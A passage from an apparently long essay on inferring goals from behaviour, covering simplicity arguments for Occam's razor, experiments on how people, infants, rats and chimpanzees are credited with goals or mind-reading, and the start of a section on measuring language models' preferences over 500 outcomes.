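where ξ is the average, μ_i is one of the probability distributions in it and *x* is the data. Any positive weights satisfy it, including weights that favour long programs as far as the need for a finite total allows. Sterkenburg adds that one can rewrite Solomonoff's own priors as averages with many other systems of weights, or in forms where the link with short programs disappears.

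Sterkenburg also does not think Solomonoff's theory is useful as an ideal to approximate, because for any prediction method that a computer can run, someone can design a universal language in which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) summarises his earlier work as showing that some arguments for simplicity reduce to an assumption that the world is computable. The paper also reports that neural networks with random settings tend to compute simple functions, meaning ones that a standard compression program can shorten. Sterkenburg calls the finding interesting, but sees it as evidence of one particular bias, whose success depends on the kind of data.

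Fixing the vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the shortest account is best either. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits the examples, meaning the one that rules out the least. In one of his cases, "*z*" and the longer "*j* and *k*" both fit, but "*j* and *k*" is weaker because it is compatible with four of the possible complete descriptions, while "*z*" is compatible with two. He proves, within his own formal framework, that the weaker statement is more likely to carry over to new cases if all tasks are equally likely. When hypotheses for four-bit binary addition were chosen using 14 of the 16 examples, the weakest got the whole task right in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest in 24 per cent. However, the assumption about tasks is strong, and a different vocabulary could have a single symbol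 for "*j* and *k*", making it as short as "*z*".

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Sterkenburg defends a narrower argument for simplicity, which comes from statistical learning theory and doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Roughly, an observer who chooses from a small set of hypotheses has few chances of finding one that fits by luck, so a good fit to past data is better evidence of a good fit to new data. The paper objects that "simplicity" remains vague and that its relevance to decisions is obscure. For an observer inferring goals from behaviour, the argument is a good reason to choose a short list of candidate goals before looking at the behaviour, but it doesn't help the observer decide which goals to list.

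Leuenberger (2025) gives a fuller defence in *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*. He accepts Sterkenburg's charge that one earlier argument from the convergence of Solomonoff's predictions is circular. He appeals to common sense to choose a language. The lambda calculus is a universal language with only one kind of step, substituting one expression into another, and he thinks simplifying it further would make no practical difference. He also argues for preferring such a language without presupposing Occam's razor. In a language with a large library, a complicated model can have a short program because the library contains most of it, so the program's length understates how much information the model uses.

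This is a good reply to Müller's contrived machine, which has a million random bits in its library. It is less decisive for goals, because a few bits can change which of two accounts is shorter, and several equally plain languages may differ by more than a few bits. Some of the difference also comes from how the observer encodes the woman's surroundings before writing any program.

In his main argument, Leuenberger takes all the models of some very large size that fit past observations and gives each one vote on what will happen next. He argues that the winning prediction will agree with that of the simplest models, even though all the voting models are complicated. Roughly, this is because a short model can be elaborated in more ways than a long one. With 1,000 bits available, a core of 10 bits leaves 990 to fill and a core of 20 leaves 980, which allows about a thousand times fewer elaborations.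 But the vote is only on predictions. Models in which the woman wants the 7.52 and models in which she dreads it all predict that she will be on the platform tomorrow, so the vote cannot show which of them are right.

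## Experiments on how people attribute goals

The woman's neighbours would all say that she wants the 7.52 and doesn't dread it, so they must share assumptions that don't come from her behaviour. Psychologists have looked for these assumptions by showing people commuters, patients and moving dots, and asking for explanations. The answers show which explanations people find convincing, but not whether people are right about anyone's goals, because the dots have no goals and the experimenters made up the commuters.

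### Moving dots with one goal or several

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, describe a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to a single destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have gone to post a letter and now be heading somewhere else. Baker and colleagues built a model for each explanation and tested which model best predicted people's judgements.

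All the models use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The first factor on the right measures fit. Baker and colleagues calculate it by assuming a planner that usually takes the shortest route, with a parameter β for how reliably it does so. The models differ in the second factor, the prior. In the fixed-goal model, a figure heads for one place until it gets there. In the changing-goal model, it adopts a new goal after each move with probability γ. In the subgoal model, there is a probability κ that it has to pass through another place first.

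They also tested a simple rule that the figure wants whatever it has just moved toward, which is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1. This last-move rule is the closest of the four to a separate-preferences account, because it treats the goal of each move as unconnected to the goal of the next.

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched 99 short animations of a dot on a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The experimenters said the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each animation stopped partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were compared with it. In the second experiment, 16 participants saw a longer stretch of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants predicted an alien's route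 from a new starting place.

| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging an earlier moment | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The figures are correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the first experiment, all four are high because the models make similar predictions for most of the animations, such as those in which a dot goes straight to a goal.

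The useful cases are those where the dot goes round the wall even though the wall has a gap. The gap was the shorter way to goal B, so participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest moves suited both goals equally well. Under the last-move rule, the two are about equally likely. If the dot then turned toward B, participants switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability because of all the earlier moves. Only the changing-goal model matched people closely in both situations. Orseau and colleagues based their switching prior on this finding.

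How readily people accept a change of goal seems to depend on the question they are asked. The value of γ that best matched their judgements was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Encoding a change of goal therefore took 2 bits in the first and only 0.6 in the second, not counting the bits needed to specify the new goal. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second task itself may have encouraged people to see changes. The task also put the fixed-goal and subgoal models at a disadvantage, because both give a single answer for the whole path and the experimenters were asking about separate moments of it.

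### When a detour counts as a goal

The third experiment comes closest to testing how people weigh a simple goal against a better fit to a person's path. An account with enough subgoals can fit any path as closely as one likes. Someone who deviates slightly on her walks home could be stopping at the market one day and the post office the next, or just walking a little unevenly.

Participants watched an alien make up to four journeys to the same marked goal. They then rated two possible routes from a new starting place, one direct and one with a detour through a suspected stopping place. People expected the direct route when the earlier journeys had been about as short as the walls allowed. They expected the detour when the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way through the same square, and their confidence grew with the number of journeys and the length of the detour.

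The subgoal model reproduces this pattern by weighing fit against prior probability, a trade-off that statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor. The best-fitting value of κ was 0.6, so the prior favors a subgoal of some kind, but that probability is divided among all possible stopping places. If the observer spreads it evenly over the grid's 136 squares, each particular stop has a prior probability of 0.0044, compared with 0.4 for no stop at all, which makes no stop about 90 times as probable as any particular one.

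If each detour through a square is ten times as probable when the alien means to stop there, the odds after one journey are still 9 to 1 against the alien meaning to stop. They are roughly even after two journeys and 11 to 1 in favour after three. Every journey through the square adds evidence, but the observer has to specify the square only once, as with the creature's goal in the maze.

The other models fail here. The fixed-goal model predicts that the alien will always take the direct route, whatever it did before. Under the changing-goal model, each stop was a passing change of mind, so the alien is likely to change its mind again somewhere else.

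Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable the animations were under each model. In all three experiments, the model that made them most probable also best predicted people's judgements. An ideal learner watching the same animations would therefore have chosen the same kind of goal as the participants seem to have used. But the two measures ranked the other models differently. In the first experiment, the last-move rule made the animations least probable, yet it predicted people's judgements almost as well as the best model.

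The instructions limit what we can learn from the experiments about goals in general. Participants had heard that the dots were intelligent and were heading somewhere, so they only had to decide which goal a dot had, not whether it had one. The experiments also included no model in which the dot was a bundle of reflexes, like the device in Orseau and colleagues' gridworld.

### Infants and the shortest path

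People begin to assume very early in life that a figure will take a short route to its goal. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, a method in which an infant watches the same event repeatedly, loses interest, and then sees a changed version. If the changed version attracts more attention, the infant probably didn't expect it.

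The infants saw a small circle jump over a block to reach a large circle. The experimenters then took the block away. In one test the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it went straight across. The needless jump drew more of the infants' attention, although an infant who had only remembered the movement should have found the straight path more surprising because it was new. The infants had apparently understood reaching the large circle as the goal and expected the small circle to get there efficiently.

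*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) reports similar evidence from nine-month-olds. It proposes that infants begin with a "teleological stance", relating an action to a goal and to the surroundings without attributing beliefs or desires. According to Baker and colleagues' summary of this work, infants who know any two of the action, the goal and the surroundings can infer the third. For instance, if a figure jumps for no visible reason, they can infer that something may be in its way.

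Infants also seem to infer a goal rather than just record movements when they watch people. In a 1998 experiment by Woodward, discussed in Csibra's *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003), a hand repeatedly reaches for one of two toys. "It reaches left" and "it reaches for that toy" fit these reaches equally well and are about equally short. When the toys swap places, infants expect the hand to reach for the same toy, even though it is now in a different direction.

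Both experiments suggest that infants generalise by goal, but they don't show that infants do so because a goal is the shorter description. Infants also seem to assume from the start a planner that uses efficient means, which rules out the reversed twin. This assumption isn't evidence that a system really plans, because infants also apply it to circles on a screen, which don't want anything.

### Habits and plans

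Adults know that people don't always plan. In psychology, a habit is an action that someone repeats because it has worked before, without working out what it will lead to this time. "Turns left at the church" could be one of the woman's habits, and it would then belong in the second neighbour's notebook. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested when observers explain an action as a habit.

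In one experiment, 264 adults saw a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home, either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. After two trips, 94 per cent of participants predicted that the commuter would take it, and after eight trips 86 per cent did. The experimenters then told participants that the commuter had kept to the old route, and asked them why. Participants mentioned habit or routine in 43 per cent of explanations after two trips and 57 per cent after eight.

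Simplicity doesn't obviously explain why so many participants predicted a plan. "Takes the blue route" and "takes the quickest way home" are both short, and both fit every earlier trip. Participants seem to have assumed that commuters plan their journeys, and they may have assumed it too readily. Gershman and colleagues mention research in which most people who had gone through a virtual maze nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. But that was a different task, and they say they can't tell from their own data whether observers underestimate habits.

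The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the experimenters suggested that the commuter might have formed a habit, the 51 participants' estimates of the chance that he would miss the shortcut rose from about 0.3 after five days of commuting to about 0.5 after many more. Among 33 participants who read a version that didn't mention habits, the number of days made no significant difference.

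People were much more willing to attribute a habit in a story about a door. A new employee learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise, but 41 if they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case participants on average leaned towards expecting him to jam the door.

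Participants predicted more habitual behavior in circumstances that make real people act from habit. For an employee with the wrong habit, the average prediction was 33 when he was rushing to a meeting and 64 when he hesitated first. In another version, participants expected more mistakes from someone preoccupied by a meeting with his boss than from someone with nothing on his mind.

In one version of the story, the employee turns the knob the wrong way and his colleague spends the day locked in. The 41 participants asked to explain this could choose habit, accident or a wish to trap the colleague. When the employee had the wrong habit, 32 chose habit, 8 chose accident and one chose the wish.

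| Explanation | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise | Knobs at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 32 | 9 |
| Accident | 8 | 27 |
| Wanted to trap the colleague | 1 | 5 |

If the man wanted to trap his colleague, he got what he wanted, so that goal fits his behavior without assuming any mistake. Participants nearly always attributed an ordinary goal and faulty planning to him instead. They used their knowledge of what new employees usually want to make a choice that Armstrong and Mindermann say a simplicity prior can't settle. The choice also affects how much people blame him. On a scale from 0 to 100, blame averaged 69 if his knobs at home turned clockwise and 48 if he had a habit to excuse him.

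### One disease or two

Psychologists who study explanation in general can isolate the effect of simplicity better, usually by counting the causes in each explanation. In experiments from 2007, Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose imaginary patients with two symptoms. A patient could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two diseases that caused one each. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, report that her participants didn't accept the two-disease explanation until the base rates favoured it by at least 4 to 1. Participants biased towards the single disease also remembered it as more common than it had been.

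A preference that takes odds of 4 to 1 to overcome is worth 2 bits. This is much less than the 20 bits that separated the creature's goal from its computed rival, but people applied it in addition to the base rates, which should already have included any advantage of having only one disease. Unlike the tasks with dots, these tasks have a correct answer. The more probable diagnosis can be calculated from the base rates and the causal rules, so the tasks can show that people sometimes prefer simple explanations too strongly.

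Counting causes isn't quite straightforward, because one cause may explain another. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) count unexplained causes, those for which the explanation gives no further cause. If worn gears made a clock's winding mechanism fail, the explanation contains two causes, but only the worn gears are unexplained. By this count, the woman's notebook contains an unexplained preference for every entry, while on the single-goal account all those preferences come from her wish to catch the 7.52.

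Whether people favour the simpler explanation depends on which part of the judgement they are making. In *Opponent Uses of Simplicity and Complexity in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2017), participants read about elves with two symptoms. As in Lombrozo's experiments, either one disease or two could explain the symptoms, but the experimenters gave no probabilities. Of the 71 participants whose answers the experimenters used, 34 judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the single disease or both of the others. They favoured the single disease by an average of 2.19 points on a ten-point scale. The other 37 judged which kind of elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and they favoured the elf with two diseases by an average of 1.41 points.

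Johnson and colleagues conclude that people use two opposing rules of thumb. A simple explanation seems more probable in advance, and a complicated one seems to fit the evidence better. These correspond to the prior and the likelihood in Bayes' rule, or to the two terms of a two-part description length. The second rule can mislead people. In earlier experiments on drawing curves through scattered points, people judged more complicated curves to be closer to the points even when simpler curves were just as close, and tended to choose curves that were too complicated.

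The balance between the rules also depends on how reliable the causes are. Another 66 participants chose between one disease and two when the diseases produced their symptoms either always or only some of the time. The experimenters adjusted the numbers so that both explanations made the symptoms about equally probable. For instance, if each of the two diseases produced its symptom 80 per cent of the time, the single disease produced both symptoms 65 per cent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. Participants favoured the single disease by 3.81 points when the diseases always produced their symptoms, but by only 2.48 to 3.00 points when they didn't. People are rarely as predictable as a disease that always produces its symptoms, so an observer explaining a person's actions may have a weaker preference for a single cause.

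### From diseases to goals

Most experiments on simplicity concern diseases or machines, so we can only infer that people prefer one goal to several for the same reason that they prefer one disease to two. Baker and colleagues' third experiment gives this inference some support, since people didn't add a subgoal until the detours gave them a reason to. However, that experiment compared a goal with the same goal plus one stop, which is very different from comparing one goal with many separate preferences.

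Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that people favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones, and suggested that this is because people expect social events to have many causes. If so, someone who looks for a single cause when a clock breaks might still think a neighbour has several reasons for her morning walk.

It is also not entirely clear what people take a simple explanation to mean. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, distinguish "agnostic" explanations, which leave open whether other causes are present, from "atheist" ones, which exclude them. Suppose misplaced spring-plugs make a clock both run slow and skip hours, worn gears only make it run slow, and a winding fault only makes it skip hours. Each fault occurs independently in 80 per cent of clocks and always has its effect.

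| Explanation | Agnostic version | Atheist version |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-plugs | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032 |
| Gears and winding | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 |

The single-fault explanation is more probable if the explanations leave open whether the other faults are present, but the two-fault explanation is four times as probable if they rule the other faults out. In three studies with 982 participants in total, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people to compare "atheist" explanations, which rule out the other causes, and found that people tended to ignore the absent causes. This could make them prefer the simple explanation even when it was less probable. The bias weakened when the absence of a cause was necessary to produce the effects, or when the experimenters described the absence as a cause with its own effects.

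People may make the same mistake about goals, although these studies didn't test it. In ordinary conversation, "She wants the 7.52" is an agnostic explanation because it leaves open whether the woman also enjoys the walk. The single-goal account is atheist because it attributes everything she does to one goal. If there were five other things she might care about on the way, each with an independent probability of one half, the chance that she cared about none of them would be 1 in 32. A neighbour may find the single goal convincing only because they haven't thought about the other five things.

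## Inferring a hidden drive from animal behaviour

Researchers can control what happens to an animal and measure its behaviour in several ways. They can then count how many separate connections an explanation needs if it includes an inner state, and how many it needs if it doesn't.

### Nine links or six

The psychologist Neal Miller gave the standard example in 1959. An experimenter can make a rat drink by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt water. The experimenter can then measure how fast the rat presses a bar for water, how much it drinks, and how much bitter quinine in the water it takes to stop it drinking. If each treatment affects each measure separately, an account of the rat's behaviour needs nine links. If all three treatments act on one inner state, thirst, and thirst affects all three measures, six links are enough. Psychologists call an unobserved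 state like this an intervening variable.

Linking *m* treatments to *n* measures through a single state takes *m* + *n* links, which is (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1 fewer than the *m* × *n* needed to link each treatment directly to each measure.

| Treatments | Measures | Direct links | Links through one state | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
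| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

With two treatments and two measures, assuming a hidden state saves no links, and with one treatment it adds a link. The saving grows with the number of treatments and measures, much as the creature's goal saved more bits in larger mazes.

Counting links ignores their strength. Suppose each measure rises in proportion to thirst. If dry food adds 10 presses a minute and 4 ml of drinking, and salt water adds 20 presses a minute, then salt water must add 8 ml of drinking. If a single state produces all four effects, any three of them determine the fourth, whereas four direct links could have any strengths. So the two accounts make different predictions even in the two-by-two case, where they have the same number of links.

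Such predictions can fail. Miller, Bailey and Stevenson reported in 1950 that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats when food was freely available but worked less hard for food when they had to earn it. If the damage had changed only a single state of hunger, the amount they ate and the effort they made should have risen or fallen together.

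### Apes that may read minds

In 1996 the psychologist Andrew Whiten, in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, discussed a more ambitious kind of intervening variable, which is part of an ape's own picture of another animal. Apes may be mind-readers, meaning that they use information about what others see, want or know, or they may only track how others behave.

A rival with its back turned, a rival with closed eyes and a rival behind a barrier look different, but none of them can see the food. According to Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, Whiten counts an ape as a mind-reader if it groups such cases because of the unobservable state they share. Suppose the ape uses that state to decide whether to take food and whether to make a gesture. Connecting each of the three signs directly to both responses takes six rules, while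 connecting them through "doesn't see" takes five links. The saving grows with more signs, because each new sign adds two direct rules but only one link.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, notes that Whiten finds a behaviourist alternative at every level of apparent mind-reading. The alternative is more economical in simple cases, and the mental explanation becomes more economical only when the network of stimuli and responses is complex.

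A simpler model could help the ape as well as the scientist. In *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, Clatterbuck (2015) applies statistical criteria for choosing models to the models that chimpanzees might have of each other, and finds that mind-reading has an adaptive advantage. An ape that learns many separate rules from a few encounters is likely to mistake some coincidences for regularities. An ape that learns a single variable can also apply what it knows about barriers when another ape's eyes are closed.

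### Sober's test

Positing a hidden drive can shorten an account of behaviour by using fewer causal links, but that doesn't show that the drive exists. In *Black box inference*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1998) proposes an empirical test for choosing between a model that puts a variable between observed causes and effects and one that doesn't.

His later summary, *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018), explains when observation can decide between such models. If a stimulus *S* leads to a single response *R*, the chains *S* → *R* and *S* → *I* → *R* can produce exactly the same frequencies, so recording how often *R* follows *S* won't reveal whether there is a state *I* in between. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner concluded from chains like this that psychologists could predict and control behaviour without inner states. With two responses, however, the models are forks:

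- without a state, *S* → *R*₁ and *S* → *R*₂;
- with a state, *S* → *I*, then *I* → *R*₁ and *I* → *R*₂.

In the first model, the stimulus "screens off" the responses from each other. Someone who knows that *S* has occurred learns nothing more about *R*₂ by finding out whether *R*₁ occurred. In the second model, *R*₁ is evidence that the animal is in state *I*, so it makes *R*₂ more likely.

Suppose an animal gives each response on 80 per cent of the occasions when *S* occurs. Without a state, it should give both on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of them. Now suppose that *S* puts the animal into state *I* three times in four, and that it gives each response with probability 0.95 in that state and 0.35 otherwise. Each response still has a probability of 0.8, but both now occur on

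0.75 × 0.95² + 0.25 × 0.35² = 0.71

of occasions. With enough observations, an experimenter could tell 71 per cent from 64.

This is why Sober tests the models instead of counting their links. The fork without a state has two links and the fork with a state has three, so counting would favour the first whatever the animal did. But the test could not tell the models apart if *S* always put the animal into state *I*, because both models would then predict that the two responses are independent.

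*Black box inference* applies the procedure to two experiments. In one, conditioning an animal to give one response makes it more likely to give others as well (response generalization). If the responses share a state, strengthening the link from the stimulus to that state should affect them all, whereas if each response has its own link to the stimulus, strengthening one link should not affect the other responses.

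The other application concerns whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. *Snipping or Editing?* (Andrews, 2016) describes a test that Sober proposed in a 2015 book, based on two experiments that Melis, Call and Tomasello published in 2006. Chimpanzees stealing food from a competitor overwhelmingly chose an opaque tunnel over a clear one, and a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. A chimpanzee could have learned two separate rules, one about lines of sight and another about noise. Sober suggests giving the same animals both tasks within a short time. If they think about what the competitor will notice, those who choose the opaque tunnel should be more likely to choose the quiet trapdoor.

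A positive result could come from a state that affects both tasks but is not a belief about anyone's mind. For example, a chimpanzee that is unusually alert one morning might do better on both.

### Morgan's canon

Many psychologists start from a different idea of simplicity. In 1894 C. Lloyd Morgan proposed the rule now called Morgan's canon, that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it. In 1903 he added that explaining an action by a higher faculty is acceptable when there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

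The canon can conflict with the link count. If six rules about backs, eyelids and barriers fit, the canon favours them because they involve only beliefs about behaviour, whereas the link count favours the belief about what the rival sees. The primatologist Frans de Waal uses a different standard, arguing that it is simpler to attribute human-like minds to chimpanzees because evolution would then have needed fewer changes. Sober accepts the count of evolutionary changes but thinks it supports only the modest conclusion that a trait's presence in humans makes it more likely in chimpanzees.

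In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, Sober looks for a justification of Morgan's canon and doesn't find one. He ranks mental states by what they are about. If the dog Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, he has a first-order state, and if he believes that his owner sees him digging, he has a second-order state. Assuming that every animal with second-order states also has first-order ones, Fido can't be more likely to have second-order states than first-order ones, just as a basket can't be more likely to contain at least two apples than at least one. But this is true whatever Fido does, so psychologists can't use it to decide when his behaviour justifies attributing a second-order state to him.

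Applying the canon means comparing the hypothesis that an animal has only first-order states with the hypothesis that it has both first- and second-order states. We need evidence about animals to favour either one in advance, just as we need evidence about baskets to judge whether a basket is more likely to hold exactly one apple or exactly two. Sober argues that we have no suitable evidence about how common second-order states are.

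He prefers a method from statistics, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates how well a model will predict new data. The score is

log *P*(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*,

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. One of his examples bears directly on whether an animal has one goal or several. He imagines a chimpanzee that can send food to itself, to a chimpanzee in a facing cage, to both or to neither, with equal effort. It feeds both at 49 per cent of meals, only itself at 46, only the other at 3 and neither at 2. The model in which it cares only about its own food ignores the differences between 49 and 46 and between 3 and 2. A model with a second concern can fit those differences, but has to include another parameter.

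Sober does not specify the number of meals, so the table gives scores for two possible numbers. Each score is the number of parameters plus the fit lost compared with a perfect match, so the lowest score is best.

| What the chimpanzee cares about | Parameters | 100 meals | 1,000 meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's food | 1 | 50.6 | 497.1 |
| Its own food | 2 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| The other's food | 2 | 51.5 | 497.3 |
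| Both, with separate effects | 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Both, with effects that interact | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With 100 meals, the model with a single selfish goal wins. If the percentages stay the same as the number of meals grows, the model with two concerns overtakes it at about 780 meals and is slightly ahead at 1,000. In real experiments, Silk and colleagues in 2005 and Jensen and colleagues in 2006 found no sign that chimpanzees cared whether another chimpanzee got food.

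A model that posits a sophisticated state with few parameters can score better on AIC than one that posits a long list of crude rules, because AIC doesn't rank faculties as higher or lower. AIC also doesn't give the probability that a model is true. Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than a true one.

### Rats and spoiled food

A short explanation of why a rat presses a lever for food is that it has a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. A longer one is that it expects a particular food and wants it. Both predict the same pressing as long as the food stays good, so the habit is favoured both by Morgan's canon and for being the shorter explanation.

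In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson distinguished between the two accounts by making a food less desirable to rats while leaving the lever unchanged. Changing a game's rules can similarly expose a player who relies on a stored table of moves. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing the lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, which gave them an aversion to it. For one group this was the earned food, and for the other it was the free food.

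In the test, pressing produced no food, so no rat could discover that the lever now led to food it disliked. The rats with an aversion to the earned food still pressed less than the others. Illness in general can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. A stored link from lever to pressing can't explain it either, because such a link contains nothing about food and should have stayed intact until the rat pressed and tasted the food again. A represented goal easily explains the result, since the rat expects that food and no longer wants it.

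Extended training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced lever pressing in rats trained with 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats trained with 500. An observer who watched only the training would have seen both groups press the lever and eat, and would have had no reason to attribute a goal to one and a habit to the other.

The way presses earn food matters as well as the number of presses. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that spoiling the food had a greater effect when faster pressing had earned more food. The effect was smaller when food had become available only after varying intervals, so that extra presses in between earned little.

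Even in rats that press for a goal, a simple drive like Miller's thirst isn't enough to explain the pressing. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry, again without delivering any pellets. Reducing their hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets while less hungry. If hunger drove pressing directly, pressing should have fallen at once. The rats apparently had to learn what the pellets were worth to them when they were less hungry.

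An explanation without goals could add an entry to the list, "press the lever, unless the pellets have made you ill". But a rat can also lose interest in a food by eating its fill, and can earn it by pulling a chain. The list needs an entry for each combination, so two ways of losing interest and two ways of earning the food require four entries, and ten of each require a hundred. If the rat represents the food itself, it needs only one link for each way of losing interest and one for each way of earning the food, or twenty links for ten of each.

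### Behaviour rules that mimic a mind

Adding more behavioural rules is a more serious challenge in the case of mind-reading in apes. In *Chimpanzee minds* (2003), Povinelli and Vonk argue that assuming chimpanzees think about mental states makes explanations neither more powerful nor simpler. An ape can find out what a rival sees only from observable things, such as the direction of the rival's head and the presence of a barrier. A rule about heads and barriers could therefore explain any success that a belief about seeing could explain. Philosophers call this the "logical problem".

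Povinelli and Vonk can also appeal to simplicity. They reason that a mind-reader needs the same knowledge of behaviour as a behaviour-reader, plus beliefs about minds. Tomasello and Call use simplicity to argue the opposite, because one mental state explains results that would otherwise each need their own rule. Sober distinguishes a "razor of silence", by which an observer may leave an unsupported state out of an account, from a "razor of denial", by which the observer concludes that the state doesn't exist. The behaviour-rule objection supports only leaving the state out of the account.

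The early experiments favoured the sceptics. In 1996 Povinelli and Eddy found that chimpanzees were mostly insensitive to whether the person they begged from could see them. Halina notes that the animals had needed hundreds of training trials to learn to choose between two people. When Kaminski, Call and Tomasello used one person at a time in 2004, the chimpanzees did better.

Hare, Call and Tomasello tested chimpanzees in competition, which comes naturally to them. A subordinate animal could see two pieces of food, one of them hidden from a dominant rival, and tended to go for the hidden piece. A rule such as "avoid food that a dominant is facing" would produce the same choice, so the experimenters ran further versions that controlled for where the rival had recently turned. In Melis and colleagues' tunnel experiments, the chimpanzee had no looking behaviour to react to, because it had to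 consider what the competitor might see later.

Bownds (2011) describes a different approach, in which chimpanzees choose between a slanted board and a flat one. Food under a board makes it slant, so a chimpanzee looking for food chooses the slanted board. When a competitor had already chosen, chimpanzees tended to avoid the slanted board, apparently because they expected the competitor to have inferred that it hid food. A rule that others pick slanted boards would lead to the same choice, but the chimpanzee would need some way to acquire that rule.

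Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in 1998 that would make such rules harder to acquire. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles and finds that it can see through the red pair but not the blue. It has never watched anyone else wear them. If it then steals from a person in blue goggles and begs from one in red, it seems to be using its own experience of seeing. Andrews reports that chimpanzees passed a version of this test in 2015 and ravens in 2016.

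She doesn't think passing the test settles the matter. The animal might have learned only that someone in blue goggles can't do things, and might steal for that reason. Penn and Povinelli reply that the animal would still have to recognise a general condition that affects everything the wearer tries to do.

Andrews thinks that recognising such a condition is already close to mind-reading. She makes a similar objection to Sober's test with the tunnels and trapdoors. Detection needn't be mental, since litmus paper detects acid, so a behaviour-reader could connect the two tasks through the idea of being detected. Its choices would then be correlated just as a mind-reader's would.

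Halina argues that the logical problem is no special difficulty for animal research. Any theory about something unobservable faces a rival that states only the observable regularities, and scientists still accept such theories. In a second paper, *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* (2015), Halina is more cautious about what the experiments have ruled out, regarding them as severe tests of the mind-reading hypothesis but not of its behaviour-reading alternatives. So the chimpanzees' success supports mind-reading but is not strong evidence for or against the behaviour-reading accounts.

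Andrews would drop the contrast between behaviour-reading and mind-reading. Povinelli and Vonk describe behaviour-readers who know so much about how others act that no behaviour could distinguish them from mind-readers. In Andrews's view, some of that knowledge is knowledge of mental states, and a concept that groups the right behaviours together is a mental-state concept. On Sober's diagram, "notices" and "detects" would occupy the same place and have the same links, so we could not tell them apart by counting links or measuring correlations, though evidence from the brain might distinguish them.

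## Whether one goal explains a language model's choices

Experimenters can give a language model the same choice hundreds of times, reword it, and compare it with thousands of others. They can therefore collect far more choices than a rat or a chimpanzee could make, and check whether one set of values accounts for all of them.

### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so they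 used a program to pick the comparisons likely to be most informative.

They then fitted a random utility model, which allows for some inconsistency by letting the value of each outcome vary from one question to the next. Each outcome *o* has an average utility μ(*o*) and a variance σ²(*o*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

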